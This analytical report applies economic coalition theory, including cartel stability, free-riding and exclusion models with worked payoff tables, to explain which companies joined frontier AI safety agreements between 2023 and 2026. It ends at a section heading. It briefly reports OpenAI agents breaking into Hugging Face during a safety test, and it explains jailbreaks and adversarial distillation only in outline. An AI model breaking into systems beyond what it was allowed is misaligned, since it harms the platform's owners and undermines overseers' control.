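# Who joined the frontier AI safety agreements, who stayed out, and whether coalition theory predicted it

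## The agreements, the firms and the question

Frontier AI safety agreements are voluntary arrangements among the companies that build the most capable AI models. Some create a joint organisation with staff and a budget, while others are a page or two of promises, such as to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Companies have made several since 2023, in the United States, in China and at an international summit, and each time some joined and others did not.

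Two of the agreements overlapped in September 2026. Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) were planning a body to set safety standards for the most advanced AI systems. The Information reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027 (relayed in Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

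The three companies planning the standards body all signed the accord, as did three others that were not among the planners. Microsoft and Amazon are in neither group, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), an industry safety body founded in 2023. Meta is also a member of the Forum, but xAI and Nvidia are not.

It is hard to see a rule in this. Size does not explain the companies' choices, since Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are all very large. Neither do their views of the danger, since the chief executives of Anthropic and Nvidia both signed the accord despite disagreeing about it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development on 12 September, and two days later Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the warnings of catastrophe irresponsible, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

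Economists have models that predict when rivals will ally, how large the alliance will grow, and whether the companies left outside gain or lose by it. They built these models largely to study cartels and environmental treaties. The question is how well the predictions match the record of who joined the frontier AI safety agreements.

### Five coalitions

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. This excludes a firm that makes only, say, a driving system. The level keeps rising, so a firm that stops improving its models can drop out of the category.

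In practice, it is unclear which firms count as frontier developers. The first requirement on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page is evidence that a firm can "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models, so a company that mostly runs other people's models for customers could in principle qualify. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the same report by The Information, described the standards body's definition of a frontier model as still vague and added that the planners did not expect to include Meta in the first round of evaluations. Yet Meta has been a member of the Forum since May 2024, and all Forum members have to show frontier capability.

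A *coalition* is a set of firms that have joined the same organisation or signed the same pledge. This report covers five coalitions.

| Coalition | Month | Firms | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | 4, then 6 from May 2024 | Organisation |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments) | May 2024 | 16, then 20 from February 2025 | Pledge |
| AI Safety Commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (the AIIA Commitments) | December 2024 | 17 | Pledge |
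| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned as of September 2026 | 3 | Organisation |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | 6 | Pledge |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in every row except the Chinese one. Some firms counted in the table are not frontier developers under any strict definition. The UK government used the looser term "AI tech companies" when it announced the first 16 signatories of the Seoul Commitments.

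### Why competitors would cooperate on safety

Companies can save money by pooling safety research, because much of it gives the same answer whoever does it. Once one company has worked out how to test whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon, a second company that starts from nothing has mostly wasted its effort. The Forum's director told Congress in June 2026 that it had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the big technology firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other AI infrastructure. These firms could each pay for the research alone, so cost-sharing is probably the weakest of the motives.

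Fear of a rival's accident is a better one. Voters and legislators do not distinguish finely between AI companies. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the code-sharing platform Hugging Face during a safety test. Basu describes the White House accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. All the signatories agreed to the same duties: internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. A company with a spotless record would take on the same duties as the company that had the accident, which gives each company a reason to care how careful the others are.

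Developers also face common threats from outside. Meserole discussed adversarial distillation at length. In this practice, an outsider breaks a company's terms of service by collecting its model's answers on an industrial scale and training a second model on them. The copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. Someone who has done this to one developer may well try it on another, so a warning from the first helps the rest. But distillation also lets a competitor copy an expensive product cheaply. Developers would want to stop it even if they cared nothing for safety, so their cooperation against it is poor evidence of how much they care.

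### Why each might leave it to the others

*Free-riding* means benefiting from others' safety effort without sharing its cost. As an invented example, suppose a test for dangerous biological knowledge costs $3 million to develop and is worth $1 million to each of six companies. The test is worth developing because it would bring them $6 million in total, but no company would pay $3 million alone for a $1 million benefit. If all six split the bill, each pays $500,000 and comes out $500,000 ahead. But a company that let the other five pay would come out $1 million ahead, so each is tempted to free-ride.

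If one of the six companies drops out and the other five still publish the test, the five pay $600,000 each and come out $400,000 ahead. The company that left pays nothing and still gets the full $1 million benefit. Every company can work this out, but if four of them leave for this reason, the remaining two would have to pay $1.5 million each for a test worth $1 million to each of them, so they wouldn't write it.

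Published safety guidance is a *public good*, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. For example, anyone can read the Frontier Model Forum's July 2024 brief, "Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations". xAI can use it as freely as Microsoft can, though only Microsoft is a member and supports the Forum financially. If a coalition produces only public goods, a company that cares only about the output has no reason to join.

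A *club good* is a benefit that can be restricted to members. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three kinds of information with one another: weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and signs that a model has acquired a seriously dangerous capability (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). Suppose Google discovers a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets round a model's safeguards, and finds that it also works on other companies' models. Google can send a confidential report to the five other members so that they can fix the weakness. A developer outside the Forum does not see the report, so its models stay exposed.

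Members decide which side of that line each of their products falls on, and the incentive to join is only one of their considerations. Another is misuse, since publishing a working jailbreak would help the people that sharing it is meant to stop. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 describes some of the material that it hopes to share as "too sensitive to release publicly". The same update announces a plan to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. That would probably make everyone safer, but it would also give outsiders one of the few benefits that members now get for their dues.

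The *effect on outsiders* is whether a coalition's growth makes non-members better off (a positive effect) or worse off (a negative one). The published brief is a simple positive case, because if more members mean more such briefs, xAI gains from every company that joins. The planned standards body may be a negative case. On 13 September 2026 Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that the dispute was over who writes the guardrails and "whose interests the rules are protecting", and The Straits Times reported that he had recently accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A rule requiring an expensive outside audit of every new model, for example, would be a minor expense for Google and a serious one for a small competitor. Gomez is a competitor with good reason to complain early, and nobody can judge the charge until the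 body has rules.

An outsider that benefits from a coalition can stay out, but one that is harmed by it has a motive to join, if the members will admit it. One coalition can have both effects, for example by publishing free testing guides for everybody while setting standards that suit the companies that drafted them. Economists call a coalition internally stable if no member would be better off leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would be better off joining.

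### Members and signatories

A *member* belongs to an organisation with dues and duties, whereas a *signatory* has only signed a text. The Forum's members must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish their guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. They must also support outside research, take part in the Forum's workshops, commit to funding its safety work for at least three years, and show that their internal safety reviews can delay or stop a release. Signing can be much quicker. MLex (2025) reported that four companies, including Nvidia, joined the Seoul Commitments in February 2025, and that the news came out through an update to a document on the British government's website.

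A company that signs an agreement and keeps its word may well spend more than one that joins an organisation, pays its dues and attends the workshops. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which severe risks they test for and when they would hold a model back. The six companies in the White House accord promised outside audits. But an organisation is in a position to notice when a member breaks its word, and it can cut off the member's access to confidential reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to Rugaber and colleagues, said that he would name someone to oversee it, but the consequences of a broken promise are unclear.

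The planned standards body would be one of the more expensive arrangements. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, who wrote in July 2026 that its funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry". Cost may explain why six companies came forward when they only had to sign, but three did when substantial money was involved. The two numbers alone can't establish this, because they don't show how many companies had the chance to take part.

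### How many could have joined?

The *eligible pool* is the set of firms that could have joined a given coalition, and a coalition's size means little without it. If six of eight eligible firms joined, the result would be hard to reconcile with a theory that predicts most rivals will free-ride, whereas six of thirty would be roughly what the theory predicts.

The choice of pool can change the result that much for a real coalition. In July 2023 seven companies met President Biden to discuss voluntary safeguards, and within about a week four of them (57 per cent) had formed the Forum, according to AIwire's *Frontier Model Forum* page. Amazon and Meta, also among the seven, joined in May 2024, which raised the share to six out of seven, or 86 per cent. The same six members make up 30 per cent of the 20 signatories of the Seoul Commitments.

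Earlier pledges make a convenient pool because the lists already exist and using them requires no judgment. But companies also chose whether to join those pledges, so the lists tend to leave out firms that avoid such agreements. They can also miss newcomers. Only eight of Seoul's original 16 signatories had joined the agreement on access to future models at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* report. Using the Bletchley companies as the pool for Seoul would therefore have missed half of those that signed.

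Defining the pool of firms by capability fits the economics better, because companies with a model near the frontier could have the most harmful accidents, so their caution is worth most to the others. But the size of the pool depends on what counts as "near". A limit of three months behind the leading model would admit far fewer firms than a limit of a year. The pool also changes as companies catch up or fall back, so the one for the Forum in 2023 cannot be used for the accord in 2026.

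Invitations would be the best evidence of whether a company refused to join, but hosts seldom publish them. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, did not sign the White House accord. If the White House invited them, two large firms chose to stay out, and the accord drew six of at least eight companies invited. If it did not invite them, their absence is no evidence about their incentives. The same problem arises wherever existing members decide whom to admit. This may prove true of the standards body, whose membership rules were still undecided in late September, 李 reported.

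## Two models of who joins and who stays out

Economists have two kinds of model that explain differently why a company stays out of a coalition, so it matters whether an absent company declined an invitation or never received one. In a *free-riding model*, outsiders gain from the coalition, so it is hard to get firms to join. In an *exclusion model*, the coalition makes its members stronger competitors, so outsiders want to join and the members may refuse them.

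Nobody designed either kind of model with AI in mind. In the basic versions, all firms are alike and each cares only about its own payoff, which leaves out government pressure, reputation and sincere worry about the technology. A company may therefore behave as a model predicts for reasons the model does not include.

### When outsiders gain

The free-riding model comes from the study of cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry in which some firms jointly set the price and the others sell at it. The members have to hold back their output to keep the price up. Outsiders get the same price without holding back, so an outsider always earns more than a member. The economist George Stigler had noticed in 1950 that the promoter of a merger could expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from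 other firms.

The cartel may survive this because a firm that leaves also changes the price. With one member fewer, the cartel restricts output less, the price falls, and the firm that left may gain nothing. d'Aspremont and colleagues defined internal and external stability by comparing what a firm gets before and after it leaves or joins. Let M(k) be what each member gets when the coalition has k members, and O(k) what each outsider gets. The coalition is internally stable if M(k) is at least O(k − 1), because a member who leaves shrinks it to k − 1. It is externally stable if O(k) is at least M(k + 1).

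They proved that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. The proof starts with a cartel of one firm and adds outsiders one at a time until no outsider wants to join or every firm is inside. In their example, the only stable cartel size was three in any industry of four or more firms. With ten firms, the price rises by 2.3 per cent, which raises members' profits by 2.3 per cent and outsiders' profits by 4.7 per cent.

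Environmental treaties pose the same problem. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the world, and no court can make it sign a treaty or stay in one. Carraro and Siniscalco applied the cartel test to treaties in a 1993 article, the first in *Coalitions and Networks*, a collection from the Italian research institute FEEM. They required a coalition to be stable and also profitable, meaning that its members do better than if nobody cooperated. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, called a treaty "self-enforcing" if only its members' own interests hold it together. A voluntary agreement among AI developers is in much the same position.

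### A worked example with ten firms

*The economics of international agreements*, Barrett's report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), sets out a version simple enough to solve by hand. Barrett wrote this version for pollution, but it also applies to safety work.

Suppose each of n firms chooses an amount of safety effort, q. Every firm gains b from each unit of effort that any firm makes, so if total effort is Q, each firm's benefit is bQ. Each firm pays only for its own effort, which costs cq²/2. The marginal cost of effort is therefore cq, which rises as the firm does more and is ten times as high at q = 10 as at q = 1.

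A firm on its own adds effort until the cost of one more unit equals the benefit to that firm, at q = b/c. Members of a coalition of k firms also count the benefit to one another, so one more unit is worth kb to them together and each member supplies kb/c. Each member of a three-firm coalition therefore supplies three times as much effort as an outsider.

Putting these amounts into the payoffs gives

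M(k) = (b²/c)(n − k + k²/2)

O(k) = (b²/c)(n − k + k² − ½)

For internal stability, M(k) must be at least O(k − 1). Both b²/c and n cancel, leaving k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, which holds only for k between one and three. No coalition larger than three is therefore stable, regardless of how many firms are in the industry or how much safety effort costs.

With b = c = 1 and ten firms, each firm gets 9.5 if no coalition forms. The payoffs at other coalition sizes are as follows.

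| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member who left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 22 | 39.5 | 29.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

When a firm leaves a four-member coalition, it cuts its own effort from 4 to 1. The other three cut theirs from 4 to 3, because each has one fewer partner to consider. Total effort falls by 6, which reduces the leaver's benefit by 6. But its costs fall by 7.5, from 8 to 0.5, so it gains 1.5 by leaving. The only penalty for leaving is the loss of the others' effort, and in coalitions of four or more this is too small to deter a member from leaving. A firm that left a coalition of ten would lose 18 in benefits and save 49.5 in costs.

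At three members, the loss and the saving are both 4, so the third member is indifferent between staying and leaving. FAO's version of the model reaches three only by assuming that an indifferent country joins. Any membership fee would make the third firm leave, and the remaining two would each accept a fee of at most 0.5. The prediction is therefore two or three members, and closer to two if the organisation charges dues.

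With three members, such a coalition raises the combined payoff of all ten firms from 95 to 143. Full cooperation would raise it to 500, so the coalition achieves only about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

### What could hold a larger coalition together

The Frontier Model Forum has six members, twice the model's limit. This may be because members get something that outsiders do not, such as the confidential reports on weaknesses in AI models. In the ten-firm example, a member of a six-firm coalition gets 22 and could get 29.5 by leaving. A private benefit worth 7.5 to each member would make staying as good as leaving. That is about a third of the 22 a member already gets, so minor benefits such as a newsletter and a few workshops would not be enough.

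Members could also pay an outsider to join. If three members persuaded a fourth to join, each of the three would go from 11.5 to 14, a combined gain of 7.5. The newcomer would lose only 1.5, so they could easily compensate it. But Carraro and Siniscalco showed that this fails if every member remains free to leave. After the payment, the three original members would each get less than 14, and any of them could get 15.5 by leaving.

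The payments work only if some members commit to staying. In the ten-firm example, three committed members could pay three more to join and still gain. The payments would use up the committed members' whole gain at seven members and exceed it beyond that. FEEM's reprint of the article describes several such schemes, some of which reach full cooperation.

Firms also deal with one another year after year, which should make cooperation easier. If all ten cooperate until someone cheats, then go back to working alone for good, a firm that cheats gets 90.5 in the first round, because the other nine have not yet reacted, and 9.5 in each later round. If no one cheats, each firm gets 50 every round. Cooperating is the better choice as long as a firm values the next round at least half as much as the current one, which most firms presumably do.

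Barrett did not believe the threat of permanent punishment. Once a firm has cheated, all the firms would do better to resume cooperating than to keep punishing. Everyone knows this in advance, so the threat deters nobody. When he allowed only punishments that the injured parties would want to carry out, full cooperation was possible in some cases, but usually not in those where it was most valuable.

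His figures for a treaty on biological diversity show the pattern. In this version, rich countries pay for conservation in poorer ones, and every rich country benefits no matter which of them pays. In the table, the value of conservation is fixed and its cost varies.

| Cost of conservation | Most countries that can sustain full cooperation | Gain from full cooperation among 20 countries |
|---|---|---|
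| 10 | 0 | 204.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 182.3 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 12.4 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 0.2 |

When conservation is very cheap, countries do nearly all of it without a treaty. A large group can then hold together because the treaty requires almost nothing extra of its members. When conservation is expensive, countries do far too little on their own. A treaty that corrected this would bring large gains, but it would require so much of each country that most would rather leave the conservation to others.

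### Broad but shallow agreements

A *broad but shallow* agreement is one that nearly everyone signs because it asks for little beyond what they would do anyway. Barrett thought this might describe the Convention on Biological Diversity, which about 150 countries had signed. The convention might instead have brought about nearly full cooperation. The number of signatures could not settle the question because, according to FAO's text, "One datum supports both views: almost every country signed the convention."

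Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that governments might be keeping their treaties because the treaties required so little. They were responding to scholars who had observed that governments nearly always keep their treaties and had concluded that enforcement mattered little. The paper measures an agreement's depth by how far states depart from what they would have done without it. A deep agreement gives each member more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

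The depth of a safety pledge is the difference between what a company did after signing and what it would otherwise have done. The same promise to publish a safety framework is deep for a company that has never written one and shallow for one that published its framework last year. A few firms on a long list of signatories may therefore have taken on most of the new work.

The coalition size that the free-riding model predicts therefore depends on how much the coalition requires of its members. One that requires a lot should have two or three members, while one that requires very little may include nearly everybody. A large coalition counts against the model only if its members are doing a great deal that they would not otherwise do.

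Some treaties have far more than three signatories. A plant protection agreement for South-East Asia and the Pacific has 22, and an agreement on desert locusts in the Near East has 14. Both are among the agricultural treaties in FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a later chapter of the same report. Barrett compared those treaties with the prediction of three but warned against concluding much from the comparison.

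The firms or countries also don't have to be the same size. Kolstad (2014) let countries in a treaty model differ in size and found that a large country had no more reason to join than a small one, but that coalitions of large countries cut pollution more. If that holds for AI developers, the very large companies should have no more reason to join than the others, although their joining would matter more.

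### When outsiders lose

*Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies* (Bloch 1995) starts with a different kind of alliance, in which firms share research or adopt a common standard to reduce their costs. Only members benefit. The firms still compete in the market, so a fall in one member's costs hurts all the other firms.

A safety coalition could work this way. If its members pool their testing methods, each can bring a new model to market for less. If they write a standard that later becomes a condition of doing business, they will already meet it. Gomez, the head of Cohere, in effect made this argument when he accused the dominant American developers of forming a cartel.

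The model has two stages. In the first, firms form groups. Each firm in a group of size a has a cost per unit of λ − μa, so each additional partner lowers every member's cost by μ. In the second, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. A firm with lower costs produces more and takes business from the others.

Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch (2014), in *Contractually Stable Alliances*, restate the solution. With n firms in all, the grouping adds the following term to a firm's output, measured in units of μ/(n + 1):

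(n + 1)a − (the sum of the squares of all the group sizes)

The first part is the benefit of the firm's own lower costs. The second is the damage done when lower costs across all firms, including its own, push the price down. A firm's profit is the square of its output, so a larger term always means a larger profit. With eight firms, the terms are as follows.

| Group sizes | Firm in the larger group | Firm in the smaller group |
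|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 and 3 | 11 | −7 |
| 6 and 2 | 14 | −22 |
| 7 and 1 | 13 | −41 |
| All 8 together | 8 | – |

Insiders do best when the group has six members. When a sixth firm joins, each insider gains 9 from its own lower costs and loses 6 to stronger competition, for a net gain of 3. When a seventh joins, each insider still gains 9 but loses 10, for a net loss of 1. The loss is larger than the gain because the newcomer's costs fall by 5μ as it moves from a group of two to a group of seven, while each existing member's costs fall by only μ.

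In an industry of n firms, the insiders' term is largest when the group has (3n + 1)/4 members, or about three quarters of the firms. With eight firms this comes to 6.25, which rounds to six. The Forum's six members would fit a pool of eight firms, but not one of twenty. The two firms left outside then form their own group, because −22 is better than the −29 each would have if they stayed separate.

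All eight firms are identical, so the two excluded firms are no worse as partners than the other six. In Bloch's procedure, one firm proposes a group, which forms if every firm on the list agrees and then closes to new members. The two firms are left out only because they were not on the first list. If AI developers behave like this, founding a coalition is valuable in itself, and a firm that arrives late may be excluded even if it is as capable as the founders.

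In the model by Mauleon and co-authors, whether an outsider could pay the insiders to admit it depends on the size of the market and the number of firms already inside. In one example, α − λ, a measure of how much room the market leaves above costs, is 42 and μ is 1. Admitting a seventh firm would lower the six insiders' combined profit by 8.2 and raise the newcomer's by 32.4, so the newcomer could compensate them and keep most of its gain. An eighth firm would gain 30.9, but the seven insiders would lose 45.4, so it couldn't compensate them. In a larger market, where α − λ is 100, the eighth firm could just afford to.

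### Open membership

Under *open membership* any firm may join, and under *closed membership* the existing members decide. The rule makes a large difference in the exclusion model. Starting from groups of six and two, an outsider that could join freely would go from −22 to 13 by doing so. The last firm outside would then go from −41 to 8 by joining too. Once all eight are in, none would leave, because a firm on its own would return to −41.

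*Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* (Yi, 1998) showed that this holds under quite general conditions. If membership is open, the only stable outcome is a single group of all the firms. This is also best for customers, since every firm's costs are as low as possible. If members control entry, they will often keep some rivals out, and allowing entry fees does not always prevent this.

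Yi had in mind a real dispute in which Dean Witter, which issued the Discover card, complained that the Visa network had harmed it by refusing it membership. Visa answered that it was protecting the money its members had already invested in the network, and that admitting Dean Witter would reduce competition between the two cards. Both sides assumed that membership was worth having. Under the free-riding model, we would not expect a firm to go to court to join a coalition.

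However, the result about open membership depends on the firms being alike. *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (Belleflamme 1998) gives an example with four firms whose benefits from cooperation are in the proportions 1, 3, 5 and 6. The firm that benefits least stays out, though it is free to join, because joining would lower its own costs a little and its three rivals' costs much more. If the proportions are 1, 2, 5 and 6 instead, no arrangement is stable, because some firm always wants to move.

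So an outsider in the exclusion model may have declined to join rather than been excluded. A company might avoid a safety coalition because it would give its competitors more than it got back. It would be giving up a benefit to deny its rivals a larger one, which is not free-riding.

Members can also gain by leaving together. If eight firms form a single group, any six of them would do better on their own, getting 14 each instead of 8. Mauleon and colleagues found that the all-inclusive group survives if no firm may leave without everyone's consent, but that no arrangement of eight or more firms is stable if a firm needs the consent of only a majority of its partners. An exclusive coalition is therefore more at risk from most of its members regrouping without the rest than from single members leaving.

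### When knowledge leaks

In Bloch's model, the firms in a coalition can keep its benefits to themselves. Safety research is harder to keep from outsiders, because companies publish it, their staff change jobs, and some of it is obvious once a competitor has done it. The more of it reaches outsiders, the less reason a company has to accept the obligations of membership.

Yi and Shin (2000) found in *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* that when a lot of knowledge leaks, an industry-wide research coalition is rarely stable under open or closed membership, even though it would be best for society. In that case, closed membership leads to fewer, larger groups and more research than open membership. They suggested subsidizing basic-research consortia to make joining worthwhile. Poyago-Theotoky (1995) studied a single research venture with leakage and found that it would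 generally be smaller than would be best for society.

The free-riding and exclusion models are therefore two ends of a scale, and a coalition's position on it depends on the amount of leakage. A coalition can move along the scale by changing what it publishes. The Forum's plan to share information with some outside companies would move it towards the free-riding end, while a standard that only members could easily meet would move it towards the exclusion end.

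### How the predictions did in other industries

The chemical industry tried something close to a voluntary safety agreement. Canada's chemical producers' association started Responsible Care in 1985, the year after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required all members to follow a set of environmental and safety codes. The public did not distinguish much between chemical companies, so every firm stood to gain if the industry's reputation improved.

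King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other American chemical firms, using the toxic emissions reports that plants must file with the government. Large firms, well-known firms and heavier polluters were more likely to belong. But members did not clean up faster than non-members, and if anything they were slower. The programme had no outside inspectors in those years and no penalties for firms that ignored the codes. Lenox (2006) examined financial returns and found that the programme also benefited chemical firms that had not joined.

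The free-riding model assumes the second finding, and the first shows that membership alone is a poor test of the model. Many free-riders joined Responsible Care, although the model expects them to stay out, and they benefited from the programme's reputation while doing little of the work. If King and Lenox had only counted members, the programme would have looked like a success. A coalition that cannot detect or punish broken promises may attract the firms that most need the protection of its reputation.

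Research joint ventures are closer to Bloch's associations. Hernán, Marín and Siotis (2003) analysed ventures formed under two European programmes, Eureka and the European Union's Framework Programmes. Firms were more likely to take part if they were large, had been in a venture before, and were in an industry that was concentrated, did a lot of research and leaked a lot of knowledge. The effect of leakage is consistent with Yi and Shin's result, which is about whether the whole industry joins, because a leaky industry can have many ventures without one that includes every firm. The European programmes also supported many of these projects with public money, which gave firms a reason to join that neither model includes.

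Röller, Siebert and Tombak (2007), in *Why Firms Form (or do not Form) RJVs*, found that firms of similar size were more likely to pair up in American research joint ventures. Large firms had less reason to join with small ones, because a venture would help the small firm catch up. This is the mechanism in the exclusion model, where members turn away the partner that would gain the most on them.

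In 1988 nine computer companies had to choose between two alliances promoting rival versions of the Unix operating system. In a 1995 study that Belleflamme describes, Axelrod and co-authors assumed only that a firm wants to be in a large alliance and to avoid its closest rivals. Those two assumptions gave a good estimate of which firms joined which alliance.

In the 1990s five makers of mobile phone equipment, Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens, Motorola and Alcatel, shared their patents on the GSM standard with one another and withheld them from other firms. By 1996 the five had 85 per cent of the market, according to a study that Mauleon and co-authors cite. Philips, Bull and Telia were among the firms without access, so the group included five of at least eight firms. Unlike these patents, safety research is usually neither plainly valuable nor easy to withhold.

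### Five things to look for

Coalition size is the most obvious prediction to check but one of the least reliable, because it can depend on a single rule, such as whether members may leave. Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, analysed a cartel whose outsiders gain, as in the free-riding model, but assumed that a firm that joins cannot leave. Each firm then tries to commit to staying out before the others do. In an industry of ten, the first firm stays out and the other nine form the cartel, because a cartel of eight would earn them less than having none. If members of the same cartel were free to leave, no cartel of any size would hold.

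Restricted membership is not conclusive evidence of which model applies either. In the free-riding model, members should want recruits because each one raises their payoff. In the ten-firm example, a fourth member would raise the payoff of the other three from 11.5 to 14. But *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (Finus and Rundshagen, 2009) found that agreements of this kind are easier to sustain if members control entry. A safety body might screen applicants for that reason, or to keep out firms that would join only for the reputation.

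The best evidence is whether a particular outsider applied, whether anyone invited it, and what it did next. The size of the dues is also useful evidence, because high dues discourage a firm that can get the benefits free but may not discourage one that stands to lose business by staying out. The predictions below assume that the firms are roughly alike.

| What to look for | Free-riding model | Exclusion model |
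|---|---|---|
| Size | Two or three if the agreement asks a lot; most of the pool if it asks little | About three quarters of the pool, with a second group among the rest |
| Who controls entry | Usually open, and members seek recruits | Members decide, and stop admitting firms at some point |
| Why outsiders are outside | They declined to join | Members refused them or never asked |
| Cost of belonging | Low, or offset by benefits that only members get | Can be high, because outsiders would pay to get in |
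| Later entry and exit | Members leave if the costs rise; newcomers need an inducement | Outsiders keep trying to join or form a rival group; members leave mainly to regroup without some of the others |

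## The Frontier Model Forum: four founders and two later members

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing new models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting unreleased models from theft and marking AI-generated sound and images. The seven companies also agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards.

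Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum. The other three companies had made the same promise, but it did not require them to join the Forum specifically. Amazon and Meta (then Facebook) had helped found an older body, the Partnership on AI, in 2016. The Forum's four founders said in their joint announcement that they hoped to support it.

Neither model includes government pressure, which in this case came before the coalition. A company that stayed out of every such body after 21 July would have broken a public promise to the White House.

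### The three that were missing

The founders did not explain the absences. They opened membership to any organisation that developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to safety and was willing to contribute. Futurism noted at the time that Meta and Elon Musk's new AI company were missing. The explanations below are guesses, though some are better supported than others.

Capability is the simplest explanation for who founded the Forum. The founders defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this excluded every model on sale in July 2023, including their own, so they presumably meant the models they were about to build. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model available. Meta's Llama 2 and Inflection's model were clearly weaker, and Amazon was still offering its Titan models only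 to selected customers. But the White House text listed Titan beside GPT-4 when it described the industry's frontier, so Amazon at least could have argued that it qualified.

Meta may have been a special case because, three days before the White House event, it had released Llama 2 for anyone to download. A company can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied. The founders may not have wanted a member that released models this way, or Meta may not have wanted to join companies that would press it to stop. If the founders did object, they changed their minds within ten months. The Forum admitted Meta in May 2024, a month after Meta had released Llama 3 in the same way.

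Another possibility is that the four founders moved first and left the invitations for later. They were probably planning the Forum before the White House event, since they could hardly have negotiated a new organisation in five days. In Bloch's exclusion model, a firm can be left out simply because it was not on the first list. The Forum did admit other companies, but not immediately. According to its first tax return, which Siviq reproduces, it hired its executive director in October 2023 and its first employee in March 2024, and wrote its membership criteria and application process sometime between July 2023 and June 2024. Without staff or an application process, the Forum could have kept companies waiting for months without refusing any of them.

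Inflection never joined the Forum. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped trying to build frontier models, which explains its absence after that. By the end of May 2024, every company from the White House event that was still trying to build them belonged to the Forum.

### Founders that owned parts of one another

In both models, each firm cares only about its own payoff, but the four founders may have behaved more like two firms, because Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and Google in Anthropic. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and a reported $10 billion more from January 2023. Google had bought a reported 10 per cent of Anthropic by early 2023.

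In the ten-firm example of the free-riding model, a coalition of four independent firms is unstable, because a firm that leaves raises its payoff from 14 to 15.5. If the four firms instead form two pairs that each act as a single firm, the coalition is stable. A pair that left would still coordinate its own effort, but each of its firms would get 12 instead of 14. A coalition of three pairs is just stable, since each firm gets 22 whether its pair stays or leaves. The limit of three members then applies to pairs rather than firms, so a coalition of six firms is possible.

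This works only if the investor more or less controls the other company. When a firm leaves a four-member coalition, it gains 1.5 and each remaining member loses 2.5. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. A departing firm with a stake of that size in one remaining member would lose about 0.7 through the stake, so it would still gain by leaving. The stake would have to reach 60 per cent before leaving stopped being worthwhile.

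Amazon had a similar tie when it joined the Forum, having completed a $4 billion investment in Anthropic in March 2024. Meta had no comparable stake in another member. Even if the other five acted together, Meta would go from 22 to 29.5 by leaving. Investment ties could therefore help explain a Forum of four or five members, but not six.

### What a member must show, promise and pay

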